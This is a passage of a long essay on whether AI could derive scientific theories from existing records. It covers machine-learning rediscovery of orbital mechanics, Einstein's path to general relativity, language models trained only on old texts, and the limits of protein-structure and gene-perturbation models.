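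Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) made a more ambitious attempt in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They took the trajectories of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from a NASA database, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained a model on the first thirty years and kept the last three to test it.

A neural network first learns to predict how each body accelerates. One part of the network computes a force for each of the 465 pairs of bodies, and each body has one adjustable number that serves as its mass. Symbolic regression then searches for a formula that reproduces the forces. Newton's law, with the force proportional to both masses and to the inverse square of the distance, scored best out of more than a hundred million candidates.

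Lemos and colleagues are open about what they had built in beforehand:

- Forces act between pairs of bodies, and the forces on a body add up.
- Acceleration is force divided by mass, which is Newton's second law.
- The forces between two bodies are equal and opposite, which is his third law.
- Only relative positions matter. Random rotations of the data also teach the network that no direction in space is special.
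- Distances and forces enter as logarithms, in spherical coordinates.
- The final formula may use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and shorter formulas score better.

This list of assumptions includes two of Newton's three laws of motion. The program still had to find out how the force depends on mass and distance, a real discovery but a much smaller one than Newton's. The data contained the law of gravity, but the program relied heavily on the right assumptions to find it. Lemos and colleagues say that nobody can discover a theory without imposing some assumptions. In a field where no one yet knows the right ones, a machine would have to find them as well.

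The data also made the network's task easier. The database contains paths computed from a model of the solar system, not raw sightings. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory fits that model to observations, and the model already includes gravity. The network received smooth three-dimensional paths, while Kepler had to start from directions as seen from a moving Earth.

In the first stage, the network's estimates of the masses were off by 9.1% on average. After Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%, and the formula also forecast the orbits better than the network had. But the estimates remained poor for bodies that barely pull on anything else, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its response to gravity, so it has to be inferred from the body's pull on others.

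Orbital data also cannot determine the Sun's mass in kilograms, even in unlimited quantity. Orbits fix only the product of a mass and the gravitational constant, so Lemos and colleagues had to set the Sun's mass to 1 and measure the other masses relative to it. Statisticians call a quantity that the data cannot determine "not identifiable". Finding the Sun's mass in kilograms requires an experiment such as Cavendish's.

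### A transformer that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how well a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, could predict planetary motion without Newton's laws built in. They simulated ten million solar systems, wrote the positions of each sun and its planets as a sequence, and trained the network to predict what came next. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast in which each planet stays where it is.

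Good forecasts don't show that the network has a world model, an internal representation it could also use to answer other questions about the planets. Vafa and colleagues test for one with a method they call an inductive bias probe. A few examples never determine the remaining cases, so a system's predictions for those cases reveal its assumptions.

The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with 100 orbits labelled with a number that depended only on the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They trained a fresh copy of the network on each dataset and had it label other orbits. A network that relies on the Newtonian state should, across the datasets, give similar labels to orbits in similar states and different labels to orbits in different states. For comparison, they ran the same test on simple models that received the state directly. The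 transformer did badly, often treating similar states as different and different states as similar.

The researchers then trained the network to predict the force itself. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. For thousands of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression to find a law that fit its predictions. Five samples gave five different laws, all of them nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they used predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses and distances, symbolic regression found Newton's law in all five samples.

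A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the size of the force on it can't really be worked out from the orbit. To account for this, Vafa and colleagues included two labelled points from every test orbit. The network then only had to work out how the force depends on distance, but it still failed.

They also ran a small test on three 2025 language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to supply the other 440 values. These could be worked out from the data, because force times squared distance is constant along an orbit. In the published example, the product is 0.0212 at both of the labelled points shown. Most of the models' answers were poor, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and newer models have since replaced all three. In MIT's *Can large language models figure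 out the real world?*, Vafa says that the team asked whether AI had so far made the leap from predictions to world models, not whether it could.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure and found three missing assumptions.

The first is that space is continuous. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't compute distances. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, but small prediction errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off. Adding noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors.

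With these two changes the forecasts improved, but the network still fitted ellipses, much as Kepler did, instead of computing forces as Newton did. Adding the assumption that the next position depends only on the immediate past changed this. Liu and colleagues trained one network that saw the last 100 positions and another that saw only the last two, then tried to read various quantities off their internal activity. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reading, they could read the force at 0.999 from the two-position network and at about 0.9 from the 100-position network. They could read the shape and orientation of the ellipse at about 0.9 from the two-position network and at 0.998 from the 100-position network.

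Two positions and the acceleration are enough to fix the next position over a short time step, as with the apple's second difference. A network given only two positions can hardly predict the next one without computing the acceleration in some form. This restriction therefore builds in the central idea of Newton's mechanics, though not the inverse-square law. The task was also easier than Newton's, because every simulated orbit had a sun of the same mass. Liu and colleagues found the force inside the network because they knew what to look for. With an unknown law, they would have needed another way to extract it.

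The Kepler-like network forecast better because it could average out noise over 100 positions, while the Newton-like network had to rely on two. If training rewards only accurate forecasts of single orbits, it will favour the ellipse. In his post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu concludes more generally that several world models can do equally well on a narrow task and that only more varied data will separate them. He expects the geometric approach to fail on chaotic motion, where Newton's laws still work. This is another case of underdetermination, and history supports him. Kepler's ellipses describe the planets' orbits well, but they don't explain why an apple falls or why Uranus deviates from its predicted orbit.

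Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and added physics in other ways. They trained transformers on 100,000 simulated orbits and gave some of them the extra task of reporting each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant according to the modern form of Kepler's second law. Those networks forecast orbits better, even though the part that reported angular momentum was not used in the forecasts. The training labels came from the simulator, which had the masses and velocities, so the useful information again came from people who knew the physics. Christou and colleagues also caution that a network can get better at estimating accelerations without getting better at long forecasts.

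### Predictors and theories

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, think that AI in physics is moving away from theory. In their account, human physics progressed from predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did, to equations that fit the data, such as Kepler's, and then to theories built on principles, such as Newton's. AI began with programs such as BACON and Eureqa, which searched for explicit equations, but the best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately without producing equations.

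They sort discoveries into three groups: new solutions or predictions, new equations, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. AI has produced examples of the first two, but they list none of the third. They think AI lacks the judgement to tell which of many new ideas is worth years of work. They doubt that creativity is the obstacle, since AI systems have made surprising moves in mathematics. Researchers rarely write that judgement down, so a machine has little to learn it from. If they are right, the existing records of how people do science also have a gap.

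The trend may reflect what people want from AI more than what AI can do. Shalyt and colleagues themselves attribute it to incentives, and they acknowledge that work on explicit equations continues alongside work on predictors. In the orbit experiments, the network that fitted ellipses made the better forecasts, which shows how such incentives could work.

Shalyt and colleagues also accept that some subjects may have no simple theory. Physicists could often study one scale at a time and ignore the rest, but in much of chemistry and biology what happens at one scale depends on the others, and an accurate predictor may be the best anyone can get. To find out where the difficulty lies, they suggest putting AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. If the systems discover simple theories there but not in the real world, the remaining laws of nature may be too complicated to find or too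 hard to test.

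## Relativity from what was known before 1915

When Einstein set out to replace Newton's law of gravity in 1907, its only known failure was an unexplained shift of 43 arcseconds a century in Mercury's orbit. By 1915 he had a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on his example in *If Anyone Builds It* because he found the theory from so little data.

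### What Einstein had to work with

James Clerk Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism, from the 1860s, predict waves whose speed depends on two constants that physicists can measure with charges and currents in a laboratory. That speed is about 300,000 kilometres a second, which is the speed of light. The equations don't specify what this speed is relative to. Most physicists assumed that light was a wave in a medium, the ether, and that its speed was relative to the ether.

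In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect Earth's motion through the ether. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and recombined them, all on a stone slab floating in mercury. With paths of 11 metres, a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres and an Earth moving at 30 kilometres a second, turning the slab by 90 degrees should have shifted the pattern of bright and dark bands by

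2 × 11 m / (5.5 × 10^(−7) m) × (30 / 300,000)² = 0.4 of a band.

Michelson and Morley saw at most a small fraction of the shift they expected from the Earth's motion through the ether. Many physicists still kept the ether, as Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shorten in the direction of travel by just enough to hide the shift. The whole Earth would shorten by about six centimetres.

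Einstein's special relativity of 1905 dropped the ether. It assumes that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and that they all measure the same speed of light. Lorentz's theory in its final form makes the same predictions for experiments like Michelson's, so physicists could not use those data to choose between the two. They came to prefer Einstein's theory largely because it needed fewer assumptions.

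Einstein also knew of an unexplained coincidence between two kinds of mass. An object's inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass determines how hard gravity pulls on it. Objects all fall at the same rate only if the two are always in the same proportion. According to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a Google DeepMind position paper, Newton confirmed this proportionality with pendulums to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory gives no reason for it. Einstein later recalled that he had been sure of it before he knew of Eötvös's results.

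Einstein wanted a new theory of gravity because Newton's contradicted special relativity. In Newton's theory, if the Sun moved, its pull on Earth would change at once. Under special relativity, the change would take at least eight minutes to reach Earth, because no influence can travel faster than light.

### From a falling man to curved spacetime

In 1907, while writing a review of special relativity, Einstein realised that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity. Anything he lets go of stays beside him. Someone in a closed box accelerating through empty space at 9.81 metres per second squared would see released objects drop to the floor together, just as they do on Earth. According to the equivalence principle, no experiment inside a small enough box can distinguish between accelerating in this way and resting on Earth.

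The data supported this only for falling objects. Einstein assumed it also held for light, clocks and everything else, although no measurement at the time supported that.

The bending of light follows from the equivalence principle in one more step. A light ray crosses a box 3 metres wide in a hundred-millionth of a second. If the box is accelerating upward at 9.81 m/s², the floor gains on the ray in that time, so from inside the ray seems to drop by ½ × 9.81 × (10^(−8))² metres, which is less than a third of the width of a proton. If acceleration and gravity are equivalent, gravity must bend light by the same amount. By a similar argument, a clock on the floor runs slower than one on the ceiling by about one part in 10^16 for each metre between them.

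In 1911 Einstein calculated how much starlight should bend as it grazes the Sun. With modern constants his formula gives

2GM / (Rc²) = 4.24 × 10^(−6) radians, or 0.87 arcseconds,

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. That is half the correct value. The equivalence principle accounts for the effect of gravity on time, but the curvature of space bends the light by the same amount again, and Einstein didn't yet know about that.

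In 1912, Einstein used a thought experiment about a spinning disc, and no new data, to conclude that gravity is incompatible with the geometry of flat surfaces. According to special relativity, a moving ruler shrinks along its direction of motion. Rulers laid around the rim of the disc therefore shrink, while those laid along its radius don't. If the rim moves at 60% of the speed of light, its rulers shrink to 80% of their length, so more of them fit, and the circumference measures 3.93 diameters instead of 3.14. Someone on the disc also feels an outward force, which the equivalence principle treats as a kind of gravity.

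His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, showed him that the geometry he needed already existed in Riemann's work. Zahavy lists seven requirements that they set for the new theory by 1913, and they rest on quite different things:

| Requirement | What it rested on |
|---|---|
| The laws take the same form for all observers, including accelerating ones | A demand on the form of the laws |
| Gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent | Data on falling objects, extended by a demand |
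| Objects in free fall follow the straightest paths through spacetime | The same data, read as geometry |
| The energy of gravity is itself a source of gravity | A deduction from E = mc² and the equality of the two masses |
| The source of gravity is energy, momentum and pressure together | Special relativity |
| Curvature equals a constant times the source | An analogy with Newton's equation |
| Weak, static gravity and slow motion give back Newton's law | Two centuries of planetary records |

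Grossmann came very close to the final equations in 1913, but he and Einstein rejected them because they seemed to fail the last requirement. They had made a mistaken assumption about what a weak, static field looks like. The theory they published instead gave Mercury an extra 18 arcseconds a century, not 43. By the summer of 1915 Einstein knew about this misfit, and he had also found that the theory failed for rotation and that his proof of its uniqueness was wrong. He went back to the demand that the laws hold for all observers. On 18 November 1915 he announced that his revised equations gave the right figure for Mercury, and on 25 November he presented the final form:

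R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, the right side describes the matter and energy in it, and the constant κ sets how strongly the one depends on the other. For a planet with average distance a and eccentricity e, the equations turn the orbit on each circuit by

6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²).

For Mercury this is 5.02 × 10^(−7) radians per orbit, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over 415 orbits. Every quantity in the formula was known before Einstein began.

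### The eight years before the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares write that it took eight years to test general relativity on new data. British astronomers did so on 29 May 1919 by photographing stars near the Sun during a total eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the wait didn't delay any real progress, because Mercury's orbit had already made it clear that the theory was correct.

Einstein predicted in 1911 how much the Sun would bend starlight, eight years before the bending was measured in 1919, but his figure was wrong by a factor of two. He completed the full theory, which gave the correct figure, only three and a half years before the measurement. Astronomers had tried to measure the bending earlier, but rain stopped them in Brazil in 1912, and Russia interned a German team in Crimea when war broke out in 1914. Good plates from either expedition would have shown about twice the bending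 Einstein then predicted, and therefore that his theory was wrong. So for half of those eight years, he did not have a theory that anyone could have recognised as correct.

The eclipse results were also less exact than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest when they write that the measured bending agreed precisely with the theory. The full theory predicts 1.75 arcseconds. The best plates, from Sobral in Brazil, gave 1.98, and those from the island of Príncipe gave 1.61 with a larger error. A second telescope at Sobral had gone out of focus and gave 0.93, close to half the full prediction, and the astronomers set that result aside.

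Yudkowsky and Soares add that a faster civilisation could have tested the theory sooner, for instance with clocks on satellites in less than a day. This is true if the civilisation already has satellites, since a clock in a GPS satellite's orbit gains about 38 microseconds a day on one at sea level, which an atomic clock shows within hours. But the test would be a new experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one with Einstein's correction and one without, which seems to be a garbled version of a 1977 test. Engineers launched a satellite with a correction they could switch on, and left it off for about twenty days. The clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, compared with the 446.5 predicted by relativity.

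### Can a known fact confirm a theory?

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument rests mainly on Mercury, but the anomaly in its orbit had been known for decades by 1915. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has also helped to train AI models, calls the Mercury result a very good "postdiction", because Einstein adjusted nothing to get it. But it holds that explaining a known result doesn't count as much as predicting a new one, and that physicists were right to want a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares call the rule of counting only new observations a "crutch" for a civilisation whose scientists suffer from hindsight bias and sometimes cheat.

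In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour raised a sharper version of the puzzle, called the problem of old evidence, with Mercury as an example. If you are already certain of a fact, its probability is 1 whichever theory is true. Bayes' rule then leaves the odds of every theory unchanged, so a known fact could never support any theory. One solution is to ask how probable the fact would have seemed to someone who knew everything else but had never heard of it. Daniel Garber offered another solution in 1983, in which the new evidence was Einstein's discovery in November 1915 that his equations implied a number he already knew.

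Both solutions allow Mercury's orbit to count as evidence, and we can estimate how strong that evidence is. If a wrong theory is equally likely to give any value from 0 to 100 arcseconds, and anything from 42 to 44 counts as a match, then a wrong theory has a 2% chance of matching. A match therefore multiplies the odds of the theory by 50, which is between five and six bits of evidence. The match is no evidence for Hall's altered law of gravity, because he chose his exponent to produce it. Einstein had no number to choose, but he had already tried his 1913 theory on Mercury and seen it fail. Two attempts roughly double the chance of a lucky match, which reduces the evidence by about one bit.

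For a superintelligence, that discount could be much larger. If it checks a million theories against Mercury's orbit, about 20,000 wrong ones will match. A reasoner that counts its attempts accurately can allow for this, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the date of an observation doesn't matter in principle. But the more theories a mind can think of, the weaker the evidence any one old fact provides for a theory that fits it. It must then rely on simplicity or look for data that played no part in the search. Those can be old data if there are enough of them, but new measurements are often the easiest to get.

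### Rival theories and bare numbers

Other physicists besides Einstein were looking for a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published one in 1912 and improved it the following year. It described gravity with a single quantity at each point in spacetime instead of Einstein's ten, and it made all objects fall alike. In 1914 Einstein helped to show that it too could be written as a theory of curved spacetime. Nordström's theory predicted that light doesn't bend at the Sun and that Mercury's orbit turns backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century.

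A reasoner who judged only by simplicity, special relativity and falling objects might well have preferred Nordström's theory of gravity. Mercury's orbit was evidence against it. Someone who still believed in unseen matter near the Sun could have explained the orbit away, but not the eclipse observations.

Other rivals to general relativity would have passed every test available in 1919. Carl Brans and Robert Dicke published a theory in 1961 that contains an extra constant, ω, and comes closer to general relativity as ω grows. With ω = 40, it gives 42.3 arcseconds per century for the extra precession of Mercury's orbit and 1.73 arcseconds for the bending of starlight by the Sun. In 2002, radio signals from the Cassini spacecraft, passing close to the Sun, showed that ω must be above about 40,000. Someone with only the records of 1915 could have ruled out ω = 40 only by preferring a theory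 without the constant.

The form of a theory also doesn't determine every fact. Einstein's equations would look the same in a universe where gravity was twice as strong, so someone has to measure G. Changing units doesn't remove the need for a measurement, because the electrical force between two protons is about 10^36 times as strong as the gravitational force between them in any units, and nobody has derived that ratio. The equations also allow another term with its own constant, which Einstein added in 1917 and later dropped. In 1998, observations of distant exploding stars gave the first strong evidence that the constant isn't zero.

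Research on quantum gravity, which tries to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, has no observation like Mercury's orbit to check its theories against. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes an 83-page preprint of November 2026 by the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who worked extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The preprint claims finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinities, and it recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and a known formula for the entropy of black holes. Reactions ranged from praise to accusations of a publicity stunt. Nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole, so matching that formula shows only that the work agrees with other theories. Science 2.0 points out that physicists already have several candidate theories but no experiment to decide between them.

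### The argument that language models can't jump

Zahavy uses Einstein's route to general relativity to argue that today's language models could not have found the theory. He divides reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case, and he thinks AI is mastering it. Induction finds rules in many examples, which AI already does well. Abduction invents a cause for something surprising, and Zahavy's main example is Einstein's equivalence principle. Zahavy borrows the word "jump" from a letter in which Einstein described how a mind gets from experience to a theory's basic assumptions.

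Zahavy argues by elimination. Induction can't explain the discovery of general relativity, because Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly and a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Given the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, such a system would have added a planet. Deduction can't explain the discovery either, because it needs the theory's assumptions as input. Zahavy instead credits a thought experiment in which Einstein imagined how falling feels. He concludes that language models can't do this, because they have no bodies and work only with words.

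The claim is narrower than the title of his paper suggests. He grants that a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions and correct the error of 1913. He thinks such a model might also notice the clash between Maxwell's equations and Newton's absolute time. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he also concedes everyday abduction, such as a doctor picking the most likely disease from a list. As a remedy, he proposes AI systems that can act inside a realistic simulated world, where they could, for instance, cut the cable of a lift.

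The history Zahavy recounts gives reasons to doubt the rest of his argument. Einstein had a prediction error to reduce, since his 1913 theory's failure to account for Mercury's orbit was among his reasons for abandoning it. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was another published clue. Newton's theory treats this equality as a coincidence, though it holds to one part in a billion, so a program searching the literature for unexplained coincidences would have had good reason to examine it. A theory that requires the two masses to be equal also does better by the standard of compression, which Zahavy rejects. He replies that simplicity appears only at the end, after a long search through complicated failures. That is a difficulty for a weak searcher, but a superintelligence would search better.

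It is harder to judge how much having a body mattered. Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Yet he had never been inside a box accelerating through empty space, and the fact he needed to know about it, that released objects hit the floor together, can be stated in a sentence. It would take an experiment to find out whether a mind trained on sentences would think of the box.

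### A test with old books

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, as El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports. He had already described the idea to *Time* in 2025.

 

A modern model can't be used to test whether relativity could have been inferred from what was known before 1915, because its training data includes the theory. Changing the names doesn't solve this. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) pairs of theories and asked which one reinterpreted the facts, as Einstein had reinterpreted Lorentz's equations. Over five episodes, the model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% without them, where guessing gives 50%.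 Accuracy stayed at 100% only for relativity, because the model could recognise the formula.

A 1911 cut-off makes the test easier than it sounds. Text up to that year includes Einstein's equivalence principle, his argument that gravity bends light, Riemann's geometry and the measured anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The training data would already contain the jump that Zahavy considers out of reach, so the model would only have to do the part he thinks AI could plausibly manage. A cut-off before 1905 would test whether the model could make that jump.

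A more formal design, called the Einstein Test, appeared in May 2026. A committee secretly chooses a historical discovery, assembles what people knew before it, and gives the system a neutral description of the open problems. The system can then request experiments. Experts supply the results if the equipment of the period allowed the experiments, and may carry them out themselves. This is a sensible test of scientific ability, but a system that passed after asking for new data would not have shown that the existing records were enough.

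Michael Hla tried a small version with GPT-1900, a model of about 3.3 billion parameters that he trained on some 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1900. His prompts stated the conflicting assumptions, and a modern language model scored the answers. Hla had doubts about what the results showed. Noticing which assumptions conflict was a large part of Einstein's work, and the prompts supplied that part. A modern model may also score a vague sentence as a statement of relativity because its own training data covered the theory. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that GPT-1900's training in conversation used answers written by modern models, so knowledge from after 1900 could also have entered that way.

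Luo and colleagues tried to close that route in TypewriterLM, which they trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. For its conversation training, they allowed only answers made of words from a historical source passage, plus a few function words such as "the". Some later knowledge still got through, including the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library catalogues sometimes date a journal by its first volume, so later volumes had passed the date filter.

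The largest of these vintage models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report that it nevertheless knows some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Scanning errors also slow learning. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Modern transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, notes that the conversational version also depends on modern models, which judged its answers and supplied practice dialogues. Because books from before 1931 explain general relativity at length, talkie could only attempt later discoveries. In one such test, it wrote short Python programs after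 seeing examples, but the correct ones were single lines or small changes to the examples.

Luo and colleagues compared the models on school science questions and on historical events from before each model's cut-off:

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Easy science questions | Hard science questions | Events recalled with the right year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 5.6% |
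| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | not tested |

Most of the questions have four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25%. Some of the gap comes from style. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a separate common-sense test in older prose, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36% and the modern model's fell from 66% to 54%. Results also depend on how the models are tested. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that vintage models did best when scored on the probability they gave to authentic historical answers, but that commercial models were better at writing their own answers. A vintage model might therefore rate Einstein's equations above a rival's without being able to produce either.

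GPT-1900 guesses at hard school science, so it was never going to find general relativity. Its failure was predictable whether or not the records of 1900 contain enough for a superintelligence to find the theory, so it is no evidence either way. A clear success would have shown that the records were enough, even for a weak reasoner.

Larger vintage models would make a failure more informative, but the supply of old text limits their size. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Scientific papers are a small part of the surviving old text. The collection of Royal Society papers makes up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, and an English collection leaves out Einstein's papers on gravity, which he published in German.

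## Biology from databases and published papers

A human cell makes thousands of different proteins, and no equation gives their shapes or functions the way Einstein's one-line equation describes gravity. Biologists have had to measure them one at a time, and they have recorded the results in public databases and tens of millions of papers. Kelly thought that no intelligence could figure out the human body by reading all of it. But the scenario he criticised began with an AI that solves protein folding, and a version of that has since happened.

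### Protein shapes from related sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. Measuring the shape can take months or years, because they usually have to grow a crystal of the protein and scatter X-rays off it, or freeze the protein and image it with an electron microscope.

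Versions of the same protein in different species provide a clue to its shape, which tends to stay nearly the same even when many of the amino acids differ. For example, positions 20 and 75 of the chain might touch in the folded protein, held together by opposite charges. A mutation that flips one charge would weaken the protein, and a second mutation that flips the other would repair it. You would therefore expect the two positions to have changed together across living species.

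We can count this evidence in bits. If half of the species have a positive charge at position 20, and position 75 always has the opposite charge, then learning one charge gives one bit about the other. If the two vary independently, it gives none. Real correlations fall in between, and some are misleading because they are indirect. When position 20 touches 75 and 75 touches 110, 20 and 110 also tend to change together, although they don't touch. Around 2011, researchers found statistical methods that separate direct from indirect links well enough to predict the shapes of some proteins.

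AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, gets from sequences to shapes like this:

1. It searches databases for relatives of the protein and lines up their sequences.
2. A neural network goes back and forth between these sequences and a table with an entry for every pair of positions. It also compares pairs that share a position, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
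3. A second part of the network turns the table into coordinates for the atoms, and the whole process repeats a few times to refine them.
4. During training, the program compares its coordinates with shapes that researchers have measured, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold predicted protein backbones with a median error of about one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom.

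The measured shapes in step 4 come from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and had grown to about 240,000 by the end of 2025. Every entry records an experiment, and repeating them all would cost about $24 billion at a common estimate of $100,000 each. DeepMind has used AlphaFold to predict more than 200 million shapes, over 800 for each measured one. This supports the claim that existing records can reveal things nobody has found, although AlphaFold predicted individual shapes and did not produce a law of folding.

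The records were unusually well suited to predicting a protein's shape, because its sequence contains most of what determines that shape. Around 1960, Christian Anfinsen showed that an enzyme he had unfolded with chemicals would refold on its own in a test tube. AlphaFold also draws on related sequences, and it becomes much less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30. It usually predicts a single shape, though many proteins switch between several as they work. A shape alone rarely reveals what a protein does in the body, so biologists still have to find that out in the laboratory.

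### Molecules unlike those on record

Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. AlphaFold 3 (2024) is a "co-folding" model, which predicts the protein's shape and the small molecule's position together. Co-folding models need only the protein's sequence and a line of text describing the molecule, according to *PoseX* (2025), a comparison whose title says that AI defeats physics-based methods. Physics-based methods typically treat the protein as rigid and look for the best place to put the molecule.

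A newly invented molecule has no relatives in other species, however, so the models can't learn from positions that change together. They have to rely more on pairs of proteins and molecules that someone has already measured. The 2025 benchmark Runs N' Poses was designed to show how much this matters. It counts a training example as similar only if a similar pocket holds a molecule in a similar position. Accuracy depends strongly on how similar a case is to the training data, according to *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026).

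In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested co-folding models on an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. They replaced the amino acids that hold ATP in its pocket. Little would then have held a real ATP molecule there, but the models still placed it in the same pocket. This suggests that the models had learned where ATP usually binds without learning what keeps it there.

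It is less clear which kind of familiarity the models depend on. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested predictions of how strongly molecules bind to proteins and found that accuracy was linked to how well the training data covered the protein's family. Similarity to known small molecules made no detectable difference. In unfamiliar protein families, predictions were somewhat better for unfamiliar molecules, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The test used only one measure of similarity between molecules, so familiarity with the chemistry may still matter. If the result holds up, tests that pair new molecules with well-known proteins will overstate how well a model generalises.

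*Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) similarly suggests that some recent gains in programs that score how well a molecule fits a protein come from better memorisation. It also found that even a little data on a new protein improves predictions, both on average and in the worst cases. A few new measurements could therefore greatly help a drug designer working with an unfamiliar protein.

However, co-folding models have evidently learned something that carries over to unfamiliar proteins. *zPocket* (2026) trained a small add-on to find pockets on proteins using the models' internal features. The add-on beat existing methods on pockets that were not in the models' training data, including those least like it, though finding a pocket is easier than working out how a molecule sits in it. Agreement between predicted structures also indicates when a prediction is likely to be right, which helps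 researchers decide what to check first, but they still have to measure whether the molecule binds.

### Switching genes on and off

Even if you knew the shape of every protein, you couldn't predict what happens when you switch on a gene. The cell responds by making more or less RNA from many of its other genes, and researchers can measure this. But people have about 20,000 genes, which form about 200 million pairs, and the response may differ between a liver cell and a neuron. No laboratory can test every pair in every type of cell, so a model that could predict the results from existing data would be very useful.

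*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models, including five foundation models, which are large networks first trained on data from huge collections of cells. One test used leukaemia cells in which researchers had switched on 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of switching on the other 62 pairs.

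Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared the models with a simple rule that adds the separate effects of two genes on a logarithmic scale. If switching on gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and switching on gene B triples it, the rule predicts that switching on both will multiply it by six. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule.

The rule can't predict interactions, where two genes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. A model that captured how the cell works should do best on these cases. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones, or about 4%. None of the models was better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change in the cell. The models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were usually wrong.

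Some of the models were also meant to predict the effects of altering a gene when the training data contained no examples of that gene being altered. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, from 2023, reported that the GEARS model did this better than another neural network, the no-change rule and a method that spreads the effect through an inferred network of genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues added a stronger baseline, which always predicts the average response in the training data, and found that no deep-learning model consistently outperformed it.

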